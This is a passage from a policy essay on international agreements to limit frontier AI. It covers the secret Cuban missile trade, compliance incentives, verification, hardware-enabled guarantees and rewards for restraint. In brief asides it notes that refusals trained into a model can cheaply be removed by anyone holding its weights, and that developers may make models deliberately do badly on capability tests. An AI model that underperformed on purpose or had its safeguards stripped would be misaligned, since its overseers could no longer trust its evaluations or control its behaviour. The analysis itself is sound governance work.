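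The records suggest that Khrushchev would have accepted the pledge alone, and that he asked for the Jupiters when he thought he had time to bargain. The trade may still have made it easier for him to settle on October 28. The pledge would probably have achieved little without the threat, since he offered to remove the missiles only after Kennedy imposed the blockade.

### What secrecy protected and what it cost

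Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that announcing the trade would tear NATO apart, because the United States would seem to be giving up an ally's protection to improve its own. Secrecy also let the president offer the trade even though most of his advisers opposed one, and he told only a few of them about the offer. As in Libya four decades later, using a small private channel kept out people who might have wrecked the deal.

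The same secrecy left Khrushchev with little means of enforcing the promise. According to the former advisers' account in Time, Robert Kennedy had warned that the Jupiters would not be removed if the Soviets tried to treat their removal as part of a deal. Khrushchev therefore could not complain publicly about a delay without risking the reward. If President Kennedy had broken the promise outright, Khrushchev could have revealed it, and Robert Kennedy's worry about his own career suggests that this would have hurt the Kennedys. But without a letter, they could have denied making the promise, and voters had never heard it.

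Kennedy was already denying the trade on October 28, when he told his predecessors Dwight Eisenhower and Harry Truman that he had rejected it. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how he then helped a journalist friend with a magazine article about the crisis. The article made famous Rusk's remark, "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked." Kennedy also pencilled a line into a draft, which the article attributed to an unnamed official. It accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the UN, of wanting "a Munich" because he had favoured trading bases.

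The trade stayed officially secret for more than 25 years, though it came out gradually. Robert Kennedy's memoir hinted at it in 1969, and the political scientist Graham Allison concluded in 1971 that there had been a trade. In the 1982 Time article, the former advisers acknowledged a private assurance about the Jupiters but denied that it was a deal. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, admitted in 1988 that they had misled the public, and Sorensen's confession followed a year later.

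For most of that time, students and officials learned that Kennedy had won by standing firm. This made compromise look like weakness, as Stevenson discovered, though it is hard to show that it changed any particular decision. Secrecy explains only part of the mistake, because anyone who credited the threat alone was also overlooking Kennedy's promise not to invade, which had appeared in the newspapers.

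### What carries over to an AI agreement

Kennedy offered a reward that he had the authority to deliver. Negotiators of an AI agreement could do the same, for instance by offering to relax only those chip controls that Congress has not written into law. They would also have to deal with third countries earlier than Kennedy and Khrushchev did. If the United States and China settled a dispute over a data centre in another country, that country's government could refuse inspectors, as Castro did. A country that makes chipmaking equipment might want compensation for a concession made on its behalf, as Turkey did.

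The secrecy of the trade would be harder to copy in an AI agreement. Only a handful of Americans had to know why the Jupiters were leaving, and even the general counsel who oversaw their removal did not know. Far more people would have to know about a change in chip exports. A reward that depends on permanent secrecy would also be a poor basis for an agreement meant to last for years.

The pledge also benefited from a balance of power that a weaker state would lack. Khrushchev could threaten to send the missiles back, and his country had its own nuclear weapons. A small state that had stopped training large models could restart its chips if the coalition broke its word, but it could not recover the lost time.

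The biggest difference from an AI settlement is that each side could check whether the other had removed its missiles. The Americans could count missiles on the decks of ships, and the Soviets could find out whether the Jupiters had gone. That let the settlement survive Castro's refusal to admit inspectors. An AI settlement might not survive such a refusal, because a trained model is easy to copy. If a government shut down a data centre and refused to let inspectors in, a photograph of the chips leaving the country would not show whether anyone had kept the model.

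## Promising that a state which limits its AI will not be exploited or attacked

The bargain over Cuba left both superpowers about as strong as they had been before the crisis, but an AI agreement might leave one party weaker. A state that stops training large models could find that a rival has secretly continued and gained a lead that the compliant state can never close. It may also worry that the inspectors it admits will learn where to attack it.

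### Adding a rival's lead to the compliance condition

In the compliance condition, S covers everything a state gives up by complying, including its protection against a rival that races ahead. It helps to take that part out and look at it separately. Let L be the loss the state expects if a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on others and keep that position. Let x be the amount by which complying raises the chance of this happening. If S now covers only the other costs of complying, the condition becomes:

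(p − q)H + rR > S + xL

The government in the earlier example valued its training run at 50 and its chip supply at 100. It put the chance of punishment at 0.8 if it defied the coalition and 0.2 if it complied, so the left-hand side was 60, more than the 50 on the right, and it complied. Suppose it also thinks a rival has a 5 percent chance of gaining a decisive lead if the government keeps training and a 10 percent chance if the government stops, and that it would lose 500 if the rival gained that lead. Then xL is 0.05 × 500 = 25. The right-hand side rises to 75, which is more than 60, so the government now defies the coalition.

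The coalition can do little to close the gap by improving its threat or its promise to withhold it. Reducing q to zero would raise the left-hand side to 80, which is barely enough. If L were 1,000, the government would be indifferent even if it were certain to be punished for defiance and never punished for compliance. Reducing x works better, since with L at 500 the government complies once x falls below two percentage points. The rival could also reduce L by credibly promising not to use its lead.

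No government can estimate x this precisely. But when L is very large, a small change in x can reverse the decision, so vague reassurance about what a rival is doing may not help much.

### A promise not to exploit a decisive lead

Patell and Guest study the hardest case for this promise. They suppose that the United States is certain to gain a decisive advantage through AI, and ask how it could persuade a frightened rival not to start a war to prevent that. They do not assume that such an advantage is possible. It would require limiting the damage from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level the United States could bear. Several writers they cite doubt that this can be done, but a rival might still act out of fear that it can.

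The game has two states, A and B, and A is on course for a decisive advantage. A's leader would gain V_D from exploiting B if aggressive and nothing if peaceful, and only A knows which type the leader is. A first promises not to exploit B and accepts a penalty, m, if it breaks the promise. B then either attacks to prevent the advantage, in which case each side loses c, or waits. If B waits, A gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit B. If it does, B loses V_B, which is greater than c. If A keeps its promise, both sides get zero.

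An aggressive leader who breaks the promise ends up with V_D − m, so the promise holds only if:

m ≥ V_D

Suppose V_D is 100. If m is 60, an aggressive leader still gains 40 by breaking the promise, and B has to guess which kind of leader it faces. If m is 120, the same leader would lose 20 by breaking it. B can then wait safely even if it is sure that A's leader is aggressive.

Peaceful and aggressive leaders both make the promise, because otherwise B would attack, so B cannot use it to tell them apart. The promise works by changing what an aggressive leader does later. Patell and Guest find one exception. Some aggressive leaders might be so afraid of losing an unused lead that they would rather fight at once. If the penalty is at least V_D + c, such a leader refuses to make the promise, and B can infer from the refusal that the leader is aggressive.

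A sunk cost cannot serve either purpose. The table shows what an aggressive leader would end up with in each case, with V_D still at 100.

| Cost attached to the promise | If the leader breaks it | If the leader keeps it | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 60 for breaking it | 40 | 0 | No |
| Penalty of 120 for breaking it | −20 | 0 | Yes |
| 60 paid in advance | 40 | −60 | No |
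| 120 paid in advance | −20 | −120 | No |

Money paid in advance lowers the leader's payoff equally whether it keeps or breaks its promise, so it always does 100 better by breaking it. The payment also doesn't distinguish a peaceful leader from an aggressive one. Suppose a war would cost each side 30. A peaceful leader would pay up to 30 to avoid it. An aggressive leader would pay up to 130, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to gain 100 by breaking the promise. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore also deter the peaceful one.

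Even a penalty that depends on later conduct may be too small, because A's growing power affects both sides of the inequality. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. The gain from dominance, V_D, could be enormous, and m may shrink because a state with a decisive advantage would suffer less from losing other states' cooperation. A deposit that looks huge today could be trivial to a state whose economy AI has made many times larger.

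Patell and Guest's type-shift problem is that a peaceful leader may become aggressive, or lose office to someone who is. In their model, B waits only if the chance of this is no greater than c/V_B, where c is B's loss from a war and V_B is its loss from being exploited. If those losses are 30 and 300, B will tolerate a risk of up to 10 percent. They present this as a way for the promise in their tying-hands game to fail, but the calculation assumes that an aggressive leader would exploit the lead, which is true only if the penalty, m, is less than V_D. A penalty large enough to deter the most aggressive leader likely to take office would still work after a change of government, so negotiators should focus more on that possible successor than on the president who signs the promise.

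A state in an AI agreement is in a somewhat different position from B. It can leave and start training again, which is much less harmful than a war, so it will probably tolerate less risk than B. But its rival has also accepted limits, so a decisive advantage is only possible, whereas in the game it is certain.

### Measures a government could take now

Patell and Guest do not expect any single measure to be enough, and suggest combining several. The easiest is regular diplomacy. Officials who meet often can learn something about each other's aims, notice when those aims change, and point to shared benefits of AI, such as progress against disease. But what officials say today is poor evidence of what they would do with far more power.

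A less ambitious foreign policy might make the diplomacy more convincing. *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen (CSIS, January 2026), recommends a policy of "restraint", in which the United States would make fewer military commitments abroad and invest more in AI at home. The policy contains no promise about how the United States would use a lead in AI, however, and the next president could abandon it.

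Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. These would direct the system to refuse to help attack or subvert another state. Patell and Guest point out that training does not reliably produce the behaviour a specification describes. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can cheaply remove its refusals. Foreign governments would struggle to check which version the American military was using. A system that refused to plan an attack might still do general research that led to new weapons.

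Congress could require presidents to consult it before striking first with AI-enabled weapons, which would make it more politically damaging for a president to break a promise not to attack. Congress would have to word the requirement carefully. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the sixty-day limit on fighting without congressional approval did not apply. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over much sooner. Presidents can also limit their reports on some covert operations to eight congressional leaders. New rules for AI weapons might also alarm rivals, who could take them as a sign that the weapons were nearly ready.

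### Chips held abroad, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest describe three more speculative measures, which they think the United States would be very unlikely to accept today. One is to put computing power in escrow. The United States would keep a large number of AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Chips work better than money because the host never has to give them back. With a cash deposit, an aggressive government could wait until the host returned the money and then attack.

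Deciding how many chips would be enough is difficult because the number must satisfy m ≥ V_D and still be politically acceptable. The United States might also take the chips back by force. The host could reduce this danger by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone, so that an aggressor would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time. Even then, the aggressor might first copy the models that made it dangerous onto chips at home, leaving the host with only the hardware.

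States could also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, an idea that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1986. Rivals would have to be able to inspect these weapons and be confident that they made up a large part of the owner's arsenal. The owner might fake an attack to trick the weapons' sensors into unlocking them, and an enemy might hide a real attack from the sensors to keep them locked. A simpler lock could disable a missile that entered a particular country's airspace, since it would only have to detect the missile's location.

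The last is automatic degradation, in which a state arranges for some of its own assets to shut down if it strikes first. For example, a switch might cut the power to its military data centres. A false alarm could cripple a state that had done nothing wrong, and an enemy could try to trigger one. The state could also secretly build new data centres without the switch, so rivals would again have to rely on inspection.

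### Inspections that reveal too much

In an AI agreement, a state that limits its AI would get most of its reassurance from verification. If it can see what its rival is doing, it has less need to trust the rival's intentions. The rival has to show that its known AI systems stay within the limits and that it has no others.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a bargaining model to show that two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, the victim would notice a breach immediately and could respond just as it would have without a deal. So neither side would lose militarily by signing, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

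But inspections can also reveal information that would help an attacker. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a state that wants to prove it has no banned weapons at its military bases. It has to reveal where the bases are, which makes them possible targets in a later war. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Suppose a state would cheat unless inspections had at least a 70 percent chance of catching it, but inspections with more than a 60 percent chance would reveal enough to make attacking it worthwhile. No level of inspection would then be acceptable to both sides.

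The trade-off also changes the compliance condition, which has so far assumed that punishment harms a compliant state as much as a defiant one. In the earlier example, the left-hand side was 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. If what the inspectors learned would double the harm to a compliant state, the left-hand side would fall to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. That is less than the 50 the government would lose by giving up its training run, even before it considers a rival's lead.

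Coe and Vaynman think this fear explains much of Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors. Inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed this danger. Iraq had other reasons to obstruct inspectors, including the evidence of past cheating they might find, but a full amnesty for that cheating would not have removed this fear.

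Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily count battleships under construction, so no country had to admit inspectors. Air forces were harder to monitor because a factory that built civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. Large data centres are also easy to count without inspectors, but research on better algorithms is harder to monitor.

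### Ways to inspect without exposing the site

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to verify compliance while limiting the risk to their secrets in the 1987 treaty that banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, but officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American weapons plants. They then proposed intrusive inspections at a single production facility, using a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of other missiles made there. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged the inspections good enough and the risk to their secrets acceptable.

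Coe and Vaynman suggest two other remedies. An independent body could inspect both sides and report only whether they were complying. However, a state may suspect that the body is biased or that foreign spies have infiltrated it, as happened in Iraq. Better satellites and other remote sensors could make some inspections unnecessary, but they would not help much with a data centre that does both permitted and forbidden work, since the two can look the same from outside.

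*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies the problem to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor large training runs. Inspectors checking the size of a run might learn how quickly a country could mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did national security work. AI makes this worse because software that is good at detecting a forbidden run can also be used to infer other things from the same records. A government also has to worry about what future software could extract from data it hands over now, so it may share less, leaving its rival less certain and more inclined to demand greater access.

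Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Monitoring equipment would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what information had left the building. Some information would still leak. Daley also says nobody yet knows whether such a system would withstand a determined government.

### Chips that report on their own use

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building this kind of filter into the hardware. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds a separate processor to an AI chip and puts both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor monitors the chip and can issue verifiable statements, for instance that no training run on it has exceeded the ceiling, without revealing the model or the data. It can also enforce a limit by blocking forbidden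 jobs, even if someone has smuggled the chip into another country.

States could use these devices to preserve a balance of AI capability, which would make a decisive lead less likely. A cap on the computing power used in training would be fairly easy to enforce, but algorithms would keep improving, and a state with more chips could improve its algorithms faster. A cap based on tests of what a model can do would be closer to what states care about, but developers would have reasons to make their models do badly on them. States could also agree to share their leading models. The devices would let other countries run a shared model privately without copying its weights, and could prevent its developer from withdrawing it.

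Aarne and Petrie also consider a mutual veto, in which each bloc's chips would need an operating licence that the others could refuse to renew. They do not expect states to use the veto often. It is meant to let a state that has fallen behind press the leader to slow down or share its technology. A small state that limits its AI might find this less attractive, because the coalition could use the same licence to switch off its chips after it had complied. A veto that covered only the most advanced training runs would be less threatening but harder to build.

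Governments would first have to trust the devices. Each device could contain a processor from each of two rival blocs and lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. At that rate, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching someone who had altered 1,000 devices, which might be enough to deter a large secret training programme. But someone who wanted to steal a powerful model might need to alter only one device, and inspectors would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

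An agreement could not rely on flexHEGs immediately. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 estimate that the technology might take several years to develop. States would still have to track older chips that lacked it.

### Making an attack less tempting

Rivals could also promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, February 2026) proposes that the United States and China formally make such promises, instead of each threatening to sabotage the other's most advanced projects. Mazarr, a RAND researcher, does not think the two countries trust each other enough for promises to work alone. He would rely more on resilience, which includes defending AI sites, spreading them out and building spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting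 Stability*, also favour resilience over trying to win the AI race or slow it.

A state that relies on resilience does not have to believe anyone's promise. But Mazarr's list of resilience measures includes hiding parts of the AI industry, which would be hard to reconcile with an agreement that requires states to declare their chips. A restrained state could still protect its declared sites with air defences and better computer security, although Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) warn in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that rivals may treat heavy protection as a step towards breaking out. Mazarr notes that neither great power could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A small state with two or three large data centres would not have that protection, so it would depend more on the promise.

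### How quickly a breach could become decisive

Verification protects a restrained state only if it reveals a breach in time for the state to respond. Suppose inspectors take two months to find a secret training run, governments take another month to agree that it is a breach, and the restrained state needs three months to restart its own work. The cheater then has a six-month head start, roughly the lead that Scher and colleagues thought the United States had over China. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of sabotage-based deterrence, doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage, partly because the gap between them is small.

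Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the gap could widen very quickly once AI systems can do AI research without human help, because a developer could then expand its research effort enormously. Nobody knows how long it would then take to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. David Abecassis, who helped draft the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty, has argued that it could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years, which they think would give rivals plenty of time to act.

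Mazarr expects a slower and more uneven transition. Scientists would still have to test new discoveries and factories would still have to make new weapons, so a lead in AI might take years to become a military advantage. In February 2026, he also observed that neither Washington nor Beijing was acting as though a decisive moment was close, but by November their leaders were discussing AI risks in person. His point about factories is more durable, though it applies less to cyberattacks, which don't need new factories.

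A restrained state could probably recover from a six-month head start if Mazarr is right, but if Abecassis is right, it might lose everything before the inspectors finished their report. An agreement has to allow for the faster possibility, even if it seems unlikely, because L is so large. If L is 500, a breach with a 4 percent chance of becoming decisive adds 20 to the right-hand side of the condition.

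This favours monitoring that works while a model is still in training. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden run after someone has finished and copied the model is too late for a warning. He recommends continuous reports from the hardware and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity. Even these could miss a breach, because better algorithms may let a run below the ceiling produce a model the ceiling was meant to prevent. Some models also become more capable without new training when they use more computing power on each answer.

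The restrained state could also shorten its restart time by keeping its engineers together and its chips in working order. In the example, cutting the restart from three months to one would reduce the head start to four months. But every other member could do the same, and these preparations would also let a state cheat more quickly.

### Whether partial reassurance is enough

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that promises cannot solve this problem because states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. They think American assurances of peaceful intent would not comfort Russia, for example. The power-shift problem is a strong argument for their view, because if superintelligence would free its owner from every outside constraint, no penalty agreed beforehand would be large enough to deter it from breaking a promise.

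Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably fail against a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But they think real governments would be less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. It may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise only has to last until the rival catches up.

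In the game, B attacks only if it thinks the risk of exploitation is above 10 percent. Suppose B sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40 percent chance that A would get it if so, and a 60 percent chance that A would then exploit it. The combined risk is 12 percent, and B attacks. If A's measures reduce the last figure from 60 to 40 percent, the combined risk falls to 8 percent and B waits, even though it still sees a 40 percent chance that A would exploit the advantage.

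A state that can simply leave an AI agreement would be harder to satisfy. If it would lose 9 by leaving, instead of the 30 that B would lose in a war, and leaving would protect it as well as war would, it would leave at any risk above 3 percent. Reassurance about A's intentions would not be enough to keep it in. But if verification also cut the chance of A gaining the advantage from 40 to 10 percent, the combined risk would be 2 percent and the state would stay. Hendrycks and Khoja support verification too, so they disagree with Patell and Guest mostly about whether promises can add anything to it.

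## Choosing the rewards for restraint

A reward can compensate a state for what it agreed to give up, whereas verification and promises can only stop it from losing more than that. In the compliance condition, a reward adds rR, its value multiplied by the chance that it arrives. Most of the rewards proposed for AI agreements are forms of AI benefit sharing, which *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits.

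### Proposals for sharing AI's benefits

In December 1953, Dwight Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the United States would promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers, a policy called Atoms for Peace. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts the idea to AI. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI and share its benefits, especially with poorer members. They would also use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting them.

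The benefits were meant to compensate members for the burden of regulation. Each state could choose from a menu that included subsidised use of advanced models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to the most advanced hardware and software. O'Keefe saw that states might also leave by choice and keep the chips or models they had received, so he wanted the benefits to be "robust to their defection".

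Dennis and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI or Oxford, set out the options more fully. Rich states and companies could share the resources needed for AI, such as chips, data and skilled people. They could also share access to finished systems, or the money those systems earn. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with measures to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

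Membership can be a reward if outsiders lose something. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews one scheme in which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further by letting only members own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country that already has such chips would probably see this as a threat to take them away.

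Governments have so far offered little on this scale. Dennis and colleagues report that between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI. A separate American partnership pledged $100 million for training and access in developing countries.

### Four tests for a reward

A useful reward has to be something the target values. It should not add to the capability that the agreement limits, and the giver should be able to withdraw it if the target cheats. The giver also has to be able to deliver it without a new political fight at home. None of the usual rewards easily meets all four conditions.

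| Reward | Value to the target | Added danger | Withdrawal | Politics for the giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped to the target | High | High unless someone monitors them | Hard without locks built into the chips | Difficult |
| Computing power through the cloud | Fairly high | Lower, since the provider can watch for forbidden training | Immediate | Easier, as the chips stay put |
| Use of frontier models | Depends on what the target can already get | Some risk of misuse | Immediate | Fairly easy, except for rivals |
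| Safety research | Modest | Usually low | Impossible after publication | Easy |
| A share of revenue | High for poorer states | Indirect, if the money buys chips | Future payments only | Difficult |
| A seat in decisions | High for a state that wants equal status | None directly | Difficult | Depends on how much power the giver loses |

A state gains nothing from being offered access to models that it could buy without an agreement. Such an offer looks attractive because companies want foreign customers anyway, but by January 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries, and anyone could download free models that were close to the frontier. A discount would be worth more. At the time, a month of moderate use of one leading model through its developer's interface cost about $18, which Dennis and colleagues put at 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and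 17 percent in Ethiopia. But prices have been falling quickly, so a discount may not stay valuable for long.

A giver might restrict exports first to make a later offer to ease the restrictions more valuable. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing in this way to push weaker ones into bad deals. The target would have good reason to see such an offer as a threat, even if the giver called it a gift.

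Sharing technology can also draw a state into the race that the agreement is supposed to prevent. Suppose winning is worth 100 and competing costs 20. A state with a 10 percent chance of winning stays out, because its expected winnings are only 10. If shared technology raises its chance to 30 percent, its expected winnings rise to 30 and it competes. Competing then leaves it 10 better off on average, so a payment of 15, made only if it stays out, would be enough to stop it. This is a reason to prefer money, or AI applications for hospitals and farms, to anything that helps a state train large models.

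Money is also the most flexible reward, but governments have a poor record of paying it. The UN has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid, but only five of 31 met it in 2023. Companies could promise a share of very large future profits before they earn them, as the "Windfall Clause" proposed in 2019. Making such a promise costs little, but keeping it would be expensive. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit, but it has since abandoned the cap.

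Safety research is much easier to deliver because the giver often benefits from sharing it. The United States gives other countries, including China, data on objects in orbit so that satellites don't collide. For the same reason, a giver could share a method for stopping an AI system from helping to build a biological weapon. However, a giver that would share the method anyway cannot get much restraint in exchange for it.

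### When the giver can take a reward back

A reward that the giver can withdraw is safer for the giver but less reliable for the target, which lowers r. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from T7, the group of think tanks that advises the G7, describes access to AI as "fragile and reversible". It recommends binding access rights and clauses that guarantee continued service.

American policy on chip exports shows why a recipient might want them. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced chips. A week before the rule was due to take effect, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal it, and the administration then did so. A government that had planned its data centres around its place in the rule would have had to start again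 after four months.

A recipient may also come to depend on a reward. After a few years it will probably treat its cloud access as normal and losing it as a punishment, so the threat of withdrawal adds to H. This dependence helps enforce the agreement, but also lets the giver make unrelated demands, as the United States did when Hawaii's sugar industry had come to depend on American buyers. To guard against this, the giver could agree to withdraw access only after inspectors find a breach of the AI agreement, and to give notice first.

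Withdrawing rewards also raises a moral objection. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. If they are right, cutting off a country punishes people who may have had no say in what their government did, despite their claim to benefit. One of their arguments rests on human rights, and they accept that it loses force once people's basic needs are met. A coalition could therefore keep medical and emergency uses of AI open to every country and make only extra computing power conditional on compliance. This would answer only part of the objection, because their other arguments extend beyond basic needs.

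### What the nuclear treaty promised

Article IV of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty promises members "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy, but it doesn't specify an amount. Much of the help goes through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which relies on voluntary contributions of around €90 million a year and serves about 150 countries, or roughly €600,000 per country. The programme pays for useful things such as cancer treatment and pest control, but its budget is far too small to pay for a nuclear power station.

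Many developing countries complain that they accepted the treaty's restrictions and received little in return. O'Keefe calls this frustration understandable and wants recipients to help design the benefits from the beginning. Exporters also refuse to sell some of the most sensitive technology to members. Yet in 2008 they exempted India from their rules, even though it had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. States that had given up nuclear weapons could see an outsider getting a benefit that was meant for them.

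Exporters tightened their controls after India's first nuclear test, in 1974. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States. The tighter controls made later transfers safer but made the promise in Article IV less valuable. Advanced AI chips pose a worse version of this problem, because the same chips that run a hospital's software can also train a forbidden model.

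### What the Multilateral Fund paid for

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a better record. China and India stayed out at first and pressed for financial help. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of compliance for developing countries, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a safer chemical. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

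The Fund has approved more than $4 billion in spending since then. Countries have ended about 99 percent of the production and use of the ozone-depleting substances the Protocol controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. Members have since extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals but warm the climate. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the Fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries. Almost all parties have met their initial HFC targets, and world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023.

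Money was only one reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. The Protocol also restricted trade with non-members, gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, and benefited from companies already finding substitutes. Its Multilateral Fund probably mattered most in bringing in countries that could otherwise have built large new industries around the banned chemicals.

Its design also gave recipients some protection. Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. A developing country that cannot comply because its funding is inadequate can say so formally, and the other members cannot begin proceedings against it while they decide what to do.

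Even so, the Fund depends on donors' goodwill every three years. Climate Citizen's *Montreal Protocol continues to deliver on ozone reduction and climate* (2024) reports that they agreed a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. For 2027 to 2029, the Protocol's technical panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that the parties approved $695 million, which is 28 percent less than for the previous three years and a little over half of the lowest estimate.

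An AI fund could copy the rule about extra costs by paying to move chips into monitored facilities and install monitoring equipment, and by compensating firms for cancelled training runs. Accountants could estimate these costs, but they could not price the military position that a great power thinks it is giving up.

### What a near-peer wants and what other states need

China is a near-peer of the United States in AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the American lead at around seven months. A subsidy would therefore do little for China, and an offer of technical assistance might insult it. The most valuable thing the United States could offer is its own restraint, which China could not get any other way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that mutual restraint would leave both countries better off, and that these gains could pay for verification.

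China would probably also want equal status. O'Keefe's plan put the United States and its democratic allies at the centre and left open whether non-democracies could join. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would instead make the United States and China the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. A seat on the council would not add to China's computing power, and neither country could easily take the other's seat away. Critics might still accuse the American government of giving away the country's lead by granting China a seat.

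Chips are harder to judge. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about building human-level AI (Chan 2026). If he is right, chips for running existing models could be very valuable to China, while a ceiling on training might hurt it less than Americans assume. But the chips could also help China break the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a secret project can pass the frozen frontier sooner, even if the gap between the two countries stays the same.

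Suppose a secret project would need twenty months to pull decisively ahead. If China's supply of chips grew fourfold and the project grew with it, that might fall to five months. In the earlier example, the other side needed six months to respond to a breach, so the reward would have removed the safety margin. Keeping the new chips in monitored data centres would reduce this danger, but only if inspectors could see what the chips were doing.

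Chip sales to China are also already politically contested. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Trump administration's decision to loosen export restrictions could advance China's domestic computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone, and members of both parties have pressed for a reversal. The sales were not part of an agreement to limit AI. The United States can no longer offer China chips it can already buy as a reward, though it could still offer to make that access permanent.

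Most countries have no frontier developer, so they give up little by accepting a training ceiling. An agreement would mainly ask them to admit inspectors, stop smugglers and refuse to host forbidden data centres. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* lists computing power, AI skills and reliable electricity grids among these countries' priorities. About a third of the world's people still lack reliable internet access, so in some places free use of an advanced model would be worth little until someone had paid for cables and power. Such basic investments also add little to dangerous capability, but the giver cannot take back cables once they are laid.

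Such countries also want a say. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count showing that 118 countries took part in none of seven recent international initiatives on AI governance, and only the G7 members took part in all of them. ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and conflict, recommends "a funded seat at the table" for developing countries. Scher and colleagues want only a few states to be able to amend their agreement, so that it can be changed quickly. Other countries might accept that if they controlled half the seats on a benefits fund, as developing countries do in the Multilateral Fund.

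Some richer states fall between these groups. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can pay for large data centres and want the chips to fill them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends working with both states on secure data centres while making sure neither overtakes the United States in computing power. It also recommends giving other countries useful AI applications so that they feel less need for frontier computing of their own. Such a reward would both raise R and lower S, the value of the project the state has to give up.

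### Why a payment does not remove the fear of attack

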